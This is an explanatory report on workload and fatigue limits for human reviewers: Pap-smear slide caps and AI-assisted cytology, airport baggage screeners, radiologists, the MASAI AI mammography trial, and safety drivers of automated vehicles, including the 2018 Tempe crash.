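In November 1987, the Wall Street Journal published Walt Bogdanich's reports on errors in American medical laboratories, which won him a 1988 Pulitzer Prize. According to a catalogue summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, he found that about one in four cancers went undetected. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, recalls a headline about "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an "incentive to rush", and credits that headline with opening the way to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the law behind the slide cap.

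Laboratories often paid screeners by the slide, which gave them an incentive to read more slides. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Central Pathology, a California laboratory that handled about 2,600 Pap smears a day, required full-time screeners to read 100 slides a day and paid them an extra dollar for each slide beyond that. Some screeners at other laboratories had quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

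According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, California already barred laboratories from requiring a technician to read more than 75 slides a day. But technicians could volunteer to read more, and many laboratories encouraged this by paying per slide. The federal cap closes this loophole by limiting how many slides a person may examine, even voluntarily.

An early *Los Angeles Times* report on the federal rules, *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, gave the limit as 80 slides a day and noted that it had increased demand for cytotechnologists during a growing shortage. The limit is now 100, a figure based on expert consensus, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016). Pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing.

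### How the federal cap works

The cap is in section 493.1274(d) of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. ASCT's *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), from the cytotechnologists' professional society, quotes its main provisions:

- The laboratory's technical supervisor sets a maximum for each person who does the first screening, based on that person's performance.
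- The supervisor reassesses this limit at least every six months and adjusts it when necessary.
- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in any 24-hour period. This is an "absolute maximum", and laboratories must not use it as a performance target.
- The laboratory keeps records that document each person's limit.

The 100-slide limit covers work for all employers combined. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (2026) requires screeners to record the slides they examine in every laboratory and the hours they spend on them. A screener who has examined 60 slides at one laboratory can therefore examine at most 40 at another that day. Pathologists who do the first screening themselves must follow the same rules.

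The full 100 slides require at least eight hours of screening. For a shorter day, the laboratory prorates the limit:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

Someone who screens for five hours may examine up to 62 slides (62.5, rounded down). If the supervisor has set that person's daily limit at 80, the maximum for five hours is 50.

Because of this formula, the cap also limits pace: 100 slides in eight hours is 4.8 minutes per slide. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that some laboratories thought they screened too few slides to break the limit. But a laboratory with one slide a year could break it, he said, by finishing that slide in four minutes. The 4.8 minutes is an average over the day, so a screener can still rush through some slides and spend longer on others.

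Few screeners can legally reach 100 slides a day, because breaks and computer work usually leave six and a half to seven hours of screening in an eight-hour shift, and the limit for seven hours is 87 slides.

### Setting a limit from a person's own results

Bredt estimated in 2010 that laboratories set 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists' limits at the federal maximum of 100 slides a day. If he is right, most laboratories treat the individual limit as a formality, since it is unlikely that nearly everyone performs equally well at that volume. *Summary Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) cites one laboratory for having no adequate written policies for setting or prorating individual limits.

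If a screener exceeds a limit, the laboratory must rescreen every slide that person examined that day, which is a significant inconvenience. But Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch its own violation. Staff checked that nobody had screened more than 100 slides but often didn't compare the number with the hours worked.

A screener's accuracy is harder to measure than the number of slides they examine. New York's rules, for example, require laboratories to compare a screener's findings with the pathologist's and the screener's figures with those of the whole laboratory. Laboratories must also have someone re-examine 10% of the slides that a cytotechnologist called negative, although re-examiners miss abnormalities too.

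Gill's arithmetic shows how misleading the results can be. Suppose two laboratories each receive 100 abnormal slides and re-examine every slide that the first screener called normal. In the first laboratory, screeners find 90 of the abnormal slides and the second check finds five of the remaining ten. In the second laboratory, screeners find only 70 and the second check finds about four of the remaining 30. Both laboratories will record that their screeners missed about 5% of the known abnormal slides, although the screeners actually missed 10% and 30%. A limit based on measured performance is therefore reliable only if the second check is accurate.

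### When machines choose where to look

In 2003, the FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and directs the cytotechnologist to 22 fields of view, the small areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. BD's competing FocalPoint system, approved in 2008, selects ten. If the fields look normal, the screener can report the slide as negative. Otherwise, the screener has to examine the whole slide.

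The FDA initially allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first system and 170 with the second. Faison, who worked at the FDA, explains how the agency arrived at these limits. In each trial, researchers recorded how many slides people screened and for how long. They excluded days of less than four hours and data from screeners whose accuracy had fallen. They then took an hourly rate between the 85th and 90th percentiles and multiplied it by eight, without allowing for breaks.

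In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, Elsheikh (2012) objects that nobody in the trials had screened that many slides in a day. The highest ThinPrep rate, 230 a day, came from a person who averaged 4.2 hours of screening. None of the FocalPoint screeners with reported data averaged more than five hours. Faison defends the calculation as a way to set an upper limit, but not as a guide to a normal day's work.

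The original instructions also left laboratories unsure how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. The FDA addressed this in a 2010 alert that brought both machines under the general limit of 100:

- A slide counts as half if the person reviews only the selected fields.
- It counts as one if the person examines the whole slide by hand.
- It counts as one and a half if the person does both.

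In five hours, a screener could review the fields of 80 slides, which count as 40, and do both reviews on another 15, which count as 22.5. Those 95 slides would reach the prorated limit of 62.5.

In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides needed both a field review and a full review. At that rate, the new counting method allows about 139 slides in a full day instead of 200. The FDA had estimated from the trial that a field review took 1.35 minutes, but it chose weights that allow 2.4 minutes because they were easier to use and safer. Some people in the profession objected that a screener who has already looked at the fields knows something about the slide, so the full review should count as less than a whole extra slide.

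The newest system in this line uses AI to select the cells. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a neural network analyses a scan of 5,000 to 100,000 cells and presents 30 main images in a gallery, and 30 more if the reviewer needs them. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) counts each gallery review as half a slide, so one person may review up to 200 cases a day.

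In Hologic's trial of 1,994 slides, screeners and pathologists using the AI system detected 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers, compared with 74.0% by hand, but they also raised more false alarms. The company found almost no relationship between speed and accuracy among 12 screeners, whose median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. This compared different people working at their own pace, who were not screening full-time for the study, so it can't show how reviewing 200 cases a day would affect one person's accuracy.

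### Detection as the workload rose

Two studies each increased the workload of a single group of people. In the first, by Elsheikh and his colleagues, three cytotechnologists used the ThinPrep system for eight weeks. They began at their usual pace, then worked as fast as they could without sacrificing quality, and finally screened 15% more than that. The researchers told them that there was no quota and that quality must not suffer. A second team repeated the design with three people using FocalPoint for six weeks.

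| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual slides per day | 87 | 118 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Slides flagged as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

Screeners who flag a smaller share of slides may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more abnormalities. In the ThinPrep study, the share of borderline results that came with a positive test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, which suggests that the screeners had begun to let less obvious abnormalities pass. Elsheikh also reports that in most missed cases, the abnormal cells were in at least one of the fields the machine had selected, so the screener had the chance to see them.

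Only six people took part, and all of them worked through the phases in the same order, so something else that changed over those weeks could have contributed. Elsheikh replies that two laboratories with different machines got similar results. In a separate comparison in 2010, Renshaw found that the imaging system improved detection of high-grade changes at 60 to 103 slides a day but not above that.

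The FocalPoint results also show a weakness in the official count. At the faster pace, screeners examined the whole slide in 19% of cases instead of 38%. Their workload under the FDA's method therefore rose only from about 67 to 79, although they screened almost 50% more slides. They stayed well within the legal limit partly because they did fewer full reviews.

Elsheikh's time budget helps explain the misses. A screener who reads 200 slides in eight hours has 144 seconds per slide, and handling and computer work take about 91 of those. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides, the screener has about nine seconds per field.

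### Seventy slides, and the case against it

In 2011, an American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day under the FDA's count for machine-assisted screening. According to CAP Today, this allows 100 actual slides a day if 20% of them need both reviews. The limit applies to the laboratory's average, so some individuals could exceed it.

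The task force also recommended no more than seven hours of screening a day, with two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch away from the microscope. It called for full reviews of at least 15% of slides, or twice the rate of abnormal results if that was higher, to stop people from skipping them to work faster. Birdsong (2012), in *Workload Recommendations for Automated Pap Test Screening*, told the government's advisory committee on laboratories that several professional societies, including the American Society for Clinical Pathology, had endorsed the recommendations.

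The committee's minutes, CLIAC (2012), record the objections. One member said the speakers had ignored that laboratories are businesses with profit targets. Others pointed out that no evidence showed laboratories exceeding the legal limits, and that a lower cap could slow results, raise costs and reduce access to testing. FDA officials said their own studies had found no difference in accuracy between manual and machine-assisted screening. Bredt had told Paxton that some pathologists and medical directors considered the limit of 100 arbitrary and thought certain screeners might work better at higher limits, because they get into a rhythm.

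The access argument is the strongest of these, since a woman who isn't tested gets no benefit from a careful screener. The lack of violations proves little, because the task force objected that the legal limits were too high. Its survey also couldn't show how hard the largest commercial laboratories pushed their staff, because those laboratories hardly took part.

The committee supported judging the limit with data from working laboratories, and recommended standard criteria for setting each person's maximum. It acknowledged that a lower cap might improve quality but did not endorse a specific one. In 2016, Gutierrez proposed that the imaging system calculate counting weights for each screener from that person's recent performance, starting with a pilot. Hologic's 2024 instructions still use a fixed weight and a ceiling of 100.

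### New York's proposed increase

States can set stricter limits, and New York currently does. Its standard allows a screener to examine 80 gynecologic slides (mainly Pap smears) in 24 hours, or 100 slides in total if the rest are not gynecologic. A laboratory director can raise the 80-slide limit to as many as 96 for an experienced, accurate screener who examines only gynecologic slides.

In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the gynecologic limit from 80 to 100 slides and deleting the exception, which would become unnecessary. Someone who screens Pap smears for five hours could then examine 62 slides instead of 50. Laboratories would still have to set a limit for each screener and reassess it every six months, or every three months during the screener's first year with a semi-automated device.

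The proposal would align New York's cap with the federal ceiling but move it away from the professional societies' advice on machine-assisted screening. Individual limits would also matter more, because slower screeners whom the state cap now protects would depend on supervisors to set lower limits for them, which Bredt's estimate suggests supervisors rarely do.

### Pace and hours

A slide cap limits how much an employer can speed up screeners, which a limit on hours does not. In the ThinPrep study, screeners went from about 12 slides an hour to 16 in a working day of roughly the same length, and the share of slides they flagged as abnormal fell by a fifth. The federal cap at its present level would probably have allowed that increase too. Setting a cap on AI plans per reviewer would likewise require choosing a number and deciding how much each plan counts.

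The cap doesn't replace rules on hours and breaks. The federal formula allows the same number of slides for every hour, although FDA studies found that screeners performed significantly worse in the afternoon than in their first four hours in the morning.

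## Baggage screeners and radiologists: minutes at the screen and hours into the shift

Airport baggage screeners and radiologists both search images for rare faults, as cytotechnologists do. In Europe, a screener has to stop looking at images after about 20 minutes. Radiologists mostly decide how long to read without a pause. Studies of working staff suggest that neither group loses much accuracy over the first half hour, unless the images come very fast. Radiologists make more mistakes at the end of a long day or late in a night shift, but screeners on night shifts detect about as many threats as those on morning shifts.

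### The European 20-minute rule

Under point 4.1.2.11 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), cabin baggage screeners "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. The same limit applies to hold baggage and cargo. It covers only an uninterrupted flow of images, so time with no bags on the belt doesn't count. The regulation is still in force, and its current consolidated version dates from 22 March 2026.

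This rule limits continuous time at the screen but doesn't guarantee rest, because a screener may spend the 10 minutes searching bags by hand, watching the metal detector or helping passengers unpack. Someone who alternates 20 minutes of images with 10 minutes of other work can still spend five hours and 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift at the screen. The limit is also the same at any pace, so a screener sees 100 images in 20 minutes at five a minute and 240 at twelve a minute.

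Buser (2023) writes in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that the number probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, where detection often falls after about 15 minutes. Her source for this origin is a conversation with an airport security expert. Nobody seems to have derived the number from baggage screening itself.

Baggage screening differs from those laboratory tasks in ways that could matter. In Mackworth's clock test, a double step of the pointer was over in a moment, and anyone who was not attending missed it. An X-ray image stays on the screen while the screener searches it, so a brief lapse delays the search but does not necessarily make the screener miss a threat. But the screener also has to look for many kinds of object at once, partly hidden behind shoes and chargers, which the clock test did not require.

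### Measuring detection with planted threats

Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. According to Buser, about 1% to 4% of images contain a planted threat. The system records whether the screener found the threat and then shows them the result. The airport knows the right answer for these images, whereas a cytology laboratory re-examining slides relies on a second check that can also be wrong.

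Planted threats also make targets less rare, and people find a larger share of targets when there are more of them. The measured hit rate (the share of planted threats that screeners detect) may therefore overstate the share of real threats they detect.

Buser found that ranking screeners with acceptable reliability takes about 100 planted threats per person. At one planted threat for every 50 bags, each screener would have to view 5,000 images, so an airport cannot tell from one bad shift that a particular screener is tired. Researchers have instead pooled thousands of sessions to test the 20-minute rule.

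### What happens after 20 minutes

Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, studied how well screeners detected planted threats at an airport where they worked at the screen for up to 30 minutes. Time on task made no difference overall, but detection fell over time when screeners saw more than 5.4 images a minute. At that pace, they missed 6% of the threats at first, 8% after 20 minutes and 13% after 30.

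These figures come from *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a later summary by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023). A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes what appears to be the same study and puts the first two-point drop at ten minutes. On either account, a 20-minute limit prevents the worst of the decline at a busy checkpoint, but at a slow one it prevents no decline that the study could measure.

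Buser and her colleagues then ran a field experiment at an international airport. The civil aviation authority in effect granted a waiver, on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk. For 18 weeks, one group of screeners could work at the screen for up to 60 minutes, or stop sooner if they felt tired. The other group kept to 20 minutes. The researchers assigned people at random but analysed only those who completed at least eight sessions, which left 22 in the long group and 19 in the short one. Together they inspected 436,512 images in a quiet room away from the checkpoint.

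The long group detected 85.5% of planted threats, and the short group detected 85.7%. Within the long group, the hit rate fell clearly over a session only when the pace was high. According to CASRA (2023), screeners averaged 8.7 images a minute, and the decline appeared at 12.0. Only 15% of images came at a pace the researchers counted as high.

The result is less reassuring than it looks. Hit rates varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of seven percentage points. With about 20 people per group, the data are compatible with a true difference of roughly four points in either direction. The sessions were also much shorter than the permitted hour, averaging 34.7 minutes. People could leave when they felt their concentration slipping, so those still screening in the later minutes were disproportionately people who still felt fine. An airport that required everyone to stay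 for 40 minutes might get a worse result.

Buser and colleagues describe the hit rate at an average pace as stable, but their best estimate is a small decline that was not statistically significant. A much larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), suggests the decline is real. It covered 642,035 planted threats that 1,482 screeners saw over two years at one European airport. The hit rate fell within sessions even though they all lasted only 5 to 25 minutes, and it fell faster at a higher pace.

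The decline was tiny, however. A session time one standard deviation longer lowered the odds of detection by 2.6%, or about 0.3 percentage points at a hit rate of 87%. Moving screeners from the noisy checkpoint to a quiet room made a bigger difference (1.14 points), and the differences between individual screeners were larger than either effect.

### Searching faster, reporting less

In both field studies, screeners sped up as a session went on. Latscha and colleagues found that people came to spend less time on threats they missed, while their time on threats they detected hardly changed. This suggests that they were giving up the search sooner. If fatigue had simply worn out their attention, we would expect them to slow down.

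This pattern fits fairly well with Rubinstein's 2020 theory that people doing inspection work save effort, without quite deciding to, by searching more briefly and reporting fewer targets. The theory would also explain why pace matters, since someone facing 12 bags a minute has more reason to save effort than someone facing five.

Laboratory studies with professional screeners had similar results. In 2007, Ghylin and colleagues compared screeners' performance across four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, screeners found fewer threats but also raised fewer false alarms and answered faster. In a 2020 experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners inspected images for an hour, either without a break or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Their ability to tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one did not decline in either group, though both groups became less inclined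 to call a bag dangerous. The screeners without breaks reported more distress.

Neither field study could show whether screeners become less able to see threats or just less willing to report them, because neither airport's records contained proper false-alarm rates.

### Is 20 minutes the right number?

The evidence supports having some limit when the work is fast, but not 20 minutes in particular. Detection declines gradually, with no drop at that point, and at an ordinary pace the loss is small compared with the difference between a good screener and a weak one.

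Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes once other airports have repeated the experiment and checkpoints have run their own trials. The 15 screeners in the long group who answered a survey roughly agreed. On average, they said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes and that 32 minutes was the best length. They also reported no more distress than the short group. Longer sessions would help airports that screen from remote rooms, where people lose time walking to and from the checkpoint at every rotation.

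The limit could instead depend on pace, allowing 40 minutes when bags come slowly and 20 when they come fast, but the threshold is hard to choose. Meuter and Lacherez counted anything above 5.4 images a minute as fast, yet the screeners in the 2023 experiment averaged 8.7 and showed no clear decline at that rate. Bags, equipment and staff differ between airports, so each airport would probably have to set its own threshold based on how well its screeners detect planted threats.

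Schwaninger chairs CASRA and co-authored both the 2023 experiment and the larger 2024 study, and the Swiss civil aviation office helped fund the experiment. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a regulator should want confirmation from another group before it doubles the limit.

### Baggage screening at night

*Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, by Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, compared three kinds of baggage-screening shift at a European airport: night shifts starting between midnight and 3 a.m., early shifts starting between 3 and 6 a.m., and morning shifts starting between 6 and 8 a.m. The records covered 1,437 screeners, about four million ordinary bags and 82,251 planted threats.

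Screeners detected 95% of the planted threats overall, with no measurable difference between types of shift. False alarms were slightly more common outside the morning shifts, by 0.31 percentage points at night and 0.45 on the early shift. Inspection speed rose and fell over the day roughly as laboratory studies of the body clock predict.

In an earlier laboratory study by Basner and colleagues, in 2008, people who were not professional screeners also missed no more threats on a simulated night shift than on a day shift, but raised 16% more false alarms. The increase at the airport was only 2%. Riz à Porta and colleagues think it may have been smaller because screeners often worked several similar nights in a row and had partly adapted.

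Other explanations are possible. The airport considered screeners' preferences when scheduling, so people who cope badly with nights could avoid them. National rules required a 48-hour break after three night shifts. The comparison group started at 6 a.m., so its members were probably short of sleep too, as the Miami controllers were. A comparison with an afternoon shift might have shown a larger effect.

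Sessions at this airport also typically lasted about 20 minutes before the screener moved to another position. These short sessions may have helped keep detection steady at 4 a.m. If so, relaxing the limit could be safe by day but harmful at night. None of the field studies tested longer sessions overnight.

### Radiologists at the end of a working day

Radiologists face few rules of this kind. American radiology residents are subject to the same duty limits as other residents, but fully qualified radiologists are not. To stay qualified under American rules on mammography (X-ray imaging of the breast), a radiologist must read at least 960 examinations in two years. Unlike the rules on Pap smears, these rules set no maximum.

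In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues tested the effect of an ordinary working day. Forty radiologists and residents looked for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays, once before a day of clinical reading and once after. Half of the sets contained a fracture.

The researchers measured accuracy as the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The area is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. It fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after work, so readers ranked such a pair wrongly about 11.5% of the time before work and 15% after. By the end of the day, readers also felt more tired, and their eyes focused less accurately on near targets.

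This is a moderate effect from a routine day, in people who had not been up all night. An important limitation is that half the test cases had fractures, a far higher share than in most real work. Readers also knew that their answers would not affect a patient, and it is unclear whether that made them more careless when tired or equally careless at both times.

### Error rates in overnight reading

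In *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents Working More Than 10 Consecutive Hours Overnight* (2013), Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues studied residents who worked 12-hour overnight shifts at one academic hospital. Senior radiologists checked the residents' reports afterwards. Of 8,062 reports, 79 (1%) contained a major discrepancy, meaning one that could have changed the patient's treatment.

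After adjustment for the type of scan and other factors, the odds of a major discrepancy were 1.94 times as high in the last two hours of the shift as earlier in the shift. The estimate is based on only 79 events, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2. The last two hours of a night shift also come at the end of a night awake, so the study can't separate the effect of shift length from that of the time of day, and a 12-hour day shift might not show the same rise.

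Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (2020) compared fully qualified radiologists on daytime and overnight assignments in *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments as Compared with Daytime Assignments*. All the scans were of the same broad kind and had been taken outside normal hours, so the comparison is fairer than one between emergency cases at night and routine cases by day. Even these experienced doctors had a higher error rate overnight, and it was higher in the second half of the night than in the first.

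A larger but cruder analysis by Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, used 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Major errors were associated with longer shifts and with more examinations per shift. Long shifts tend to be busy, so it is hard to tell whether capping hours or capping workload would do more good.

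In *The Effects of Fatigue From Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns and Diagnostic Performance*, Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 20 bone X-rays during a normal working day and again on the morning after an overnight shift. After the night shift, the radiologists were less accurate and took longer. Their eyes stopped at 60% more points on the image, and they took 34% longer to first look at a fracture.

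Twelve people are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, but the slowing is informative because it is the opposite of what happens to baggage screeners, who get faster and report less late in a session. Radiologists after a night awake get slower and search inefficiently, so a supervisor who watched only for hurried work would catch the screeners' problem but miss the radiologists'.

### A million women in the English breast-screening programme

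The best test of the vigilance decrement in medical work comes from England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of a few dozen women. If attention fades towards the end of a batch and both readers follow the same order, both will be least attentive when examining the same women's mammograms. If one reader reversed the order, the two would be least attentive on different women's mammograms, so one could catch what the other missed.

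Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tried this in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (2016). They randomly assigned batches to be read twice in the same order or in opposite orders at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so at best readers would have found about four more cancers per 10,000 women by using opposite orders.

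*Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), a later analysis of the trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, reported that readers became faster and more accurate as they went through a batch. They raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found.

This is strong evidence because the trial was very large and the readers were doing their real job. But it covered only specialists who read short batches and knew that a colleague would look at the same images. It did not vary shift length or test reading at night, so it does not contradict the studies of overnight error rates.

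### Why minutes and hours give different answers

Over a period of minutes, the performance of experienced staff declines less than the early vigilance experiments would suggest. They control how long they look at each image and know what they are looking for, and much of what changes is how quickly they stop searching. That change makes screeners miss more when bags come fast, but it seems to have reduced the mammography readers' false alarms with almost no loss in cancers detected.

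Studies of radiologists consistently found lower accuracy after a day's reading, after a night shift and towards the end of one. Sleep pressure and the body clock explain this more naturally than boredom does, although most of these studies could not rule out differences in the cases or the staffing. Screeners on night shifts are the exception. They make a simpler decision than a radiologist who has to interpret a scan, and they change tasks every 20 minutes, but no one has tested which of these differences protects them.

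### Readers who work with AI

Breast screening also offers the best trial evidence on AI-assisted readers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones, with the system's marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every case without AI. Hernström and colleagues reported results for about 106,000 women in 2025. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

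In a screening programme, the number of missed cancers matters more. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, covered cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, so the reduced reading did not lead to more missed cancers.

MASAI did not measure fatigue, and its results combine several changes: fewer readings, a second reader only where the risk was high, and marks showing the reader where to look. The results show that a programme can sharply cut the number of readings without missing more cancers. Whether readers are less tired depends on how the employer uses the time saved. If each radiologist reads more women's scans, the number of images per shift stays the same.

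## Safety drivers and remote operators of automated vehicles

Unlike the radiologists in the MASAI trial, who used an AI system to help them read scans, safety drivers supervise a system that acts without waiting for them. Safety drivers sit behind the wheel of an automated vehicle during testing, watch the road while the software drives, and take over if it makes a mistake. Remote operators work from a control room, where some steer the vehicle and others only advise its software.

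These jobs are an early precedent for reviewing AI plans, because companies pay people to watch an AI system that is usually right and intervene when it is wrong. Investigators ruled out fatigue as a factor in the best-known failure of this arrangement, a fatal crash in 2018.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the vehicle with its own automated driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the operator's job and hours in detail.

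The safety driver had worked for ATG since June 2017 and had completed this test route 73 times in automated mode. Her job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard.

ATG originally split this work between two people, one in the driver's seat and the other recording events from the passenger seat. In September and October 2017, it gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made recording simpler, and using one operator per vehicle let ATG test more vehicles. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard. A colleague in the next seat also reminds the operator to keep watching.

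On the night of the crash, the operator was alone and streaming a television show on her phone. The last six seconds went as follows:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 seconds | The vehicle comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her |
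| About 2 seconds | Last moment when full braking would stop the vehicle in time |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds off braking for a second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |

ATG had programmed the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. By the time the delay ended, the crash was unavoidable, and ATG had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

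ATG had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the vehicle to less than 10 mph in the other three. With that system off, avoiding the collision depended on one safety driver noticing the hazard within a few seconds.

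### Distraction, complacency and fatigue

The operator got home from her previous shift at 3:15 a.m. She then had seven hours available for sleep, spent the afternoon on a trip to Tucson to see her family, and started work at 7:30 p.m. When the crash happened at 9:58 p.m., she had been on duty for about two and a half hours and driving for about 45 minutes.

The NTSB found no evidence in interviews, phone records or witness accounts that the safety driver was fatigued. These sources can't show how well she slept, but the evidence of distraction is much stronger. Her phone streamed a television show for the entire trip, and video from inside the vehicle shows her looking down for nearly a third of that time. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

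The vigilance decrement, in which attention fades gradually, does not explain this well either. She was dividing her attention from the start, since the show was already playing a few minutes before the vehicle reached a public road.

The NTSB attributed her behaviour to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Improving the software can therefore make the person monitoring it less reliable. Like approval fatigue, complacency can develop in a rested person who has learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

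ATG identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. It checked videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation, so neither this count nor a single crash reliably shows how common phone use was among its operators. Investigators found no sign that ATG had ever reviewed videos of the operator in the crash. ATG had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

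### What ATG changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed both the hours and the supervision of its operators:

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the vehicle | One | Two |
| Maximum driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
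| Mandatory break | 20 to 40 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving | A break after 2 hours |
| Fatigue | A memo telling supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment | A fatigue policy and training |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | A camera that detects when the driver looks away |

The new limits on hours would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the operator had been driving for well under two hours. The limits may still be sensible, since four hours is a long time to watch a road compared with how long screeners work without a break at a baggage checkpoint. As with Colgan Air, a crash led to stricter rules on hours even though the length of the working day was not the main problem.

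The camera and the second operator deal more directly with what went wrong, and the NTSB concluded that they began to address the failures of oversight. If the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, the camera system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. However, the camera can't detect whether someone looking at the road is paying attention to it.

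ATG also made safety depend less on the operator. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and programmed its system to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. In ATG's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. An employer that can add automatic safeguards like these relies less on keeping a person alert.

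### Who sets the hours

ATG had chosen its original 10-hour limit itself. Its vehicles were too light to count as commercial vehicles, so its operators did not need a commercial licence, and federal limits on truck drivers' hours did not cover them. Arizona required developers testing with a person on board to follow existing traffic and vehicle law, but its order on automated vehicles added no other safety requirements for them. Federal guidance in 2018 suggested that states consider rules for test drivers but gave no specific examples.

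Companies can also go further than the law requires. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it runs a fatigue management programme for its trained vehicle operators. Waymo itself describes the programme as an example of industry-leading practice, but having a programme does not show that operators are alert.

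California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which also allow companies to apply to test and deploy heavy automated trucks. The California DMV calls the rules the most comprehensive in the country (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The new rules define a test driver's duties more precisely than before. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the driver must monitor the vehicle's surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system drives, and must be able to take over immediately. This is a general duty to stay ready, which a tired driver could fail to meet at any point in a shift.

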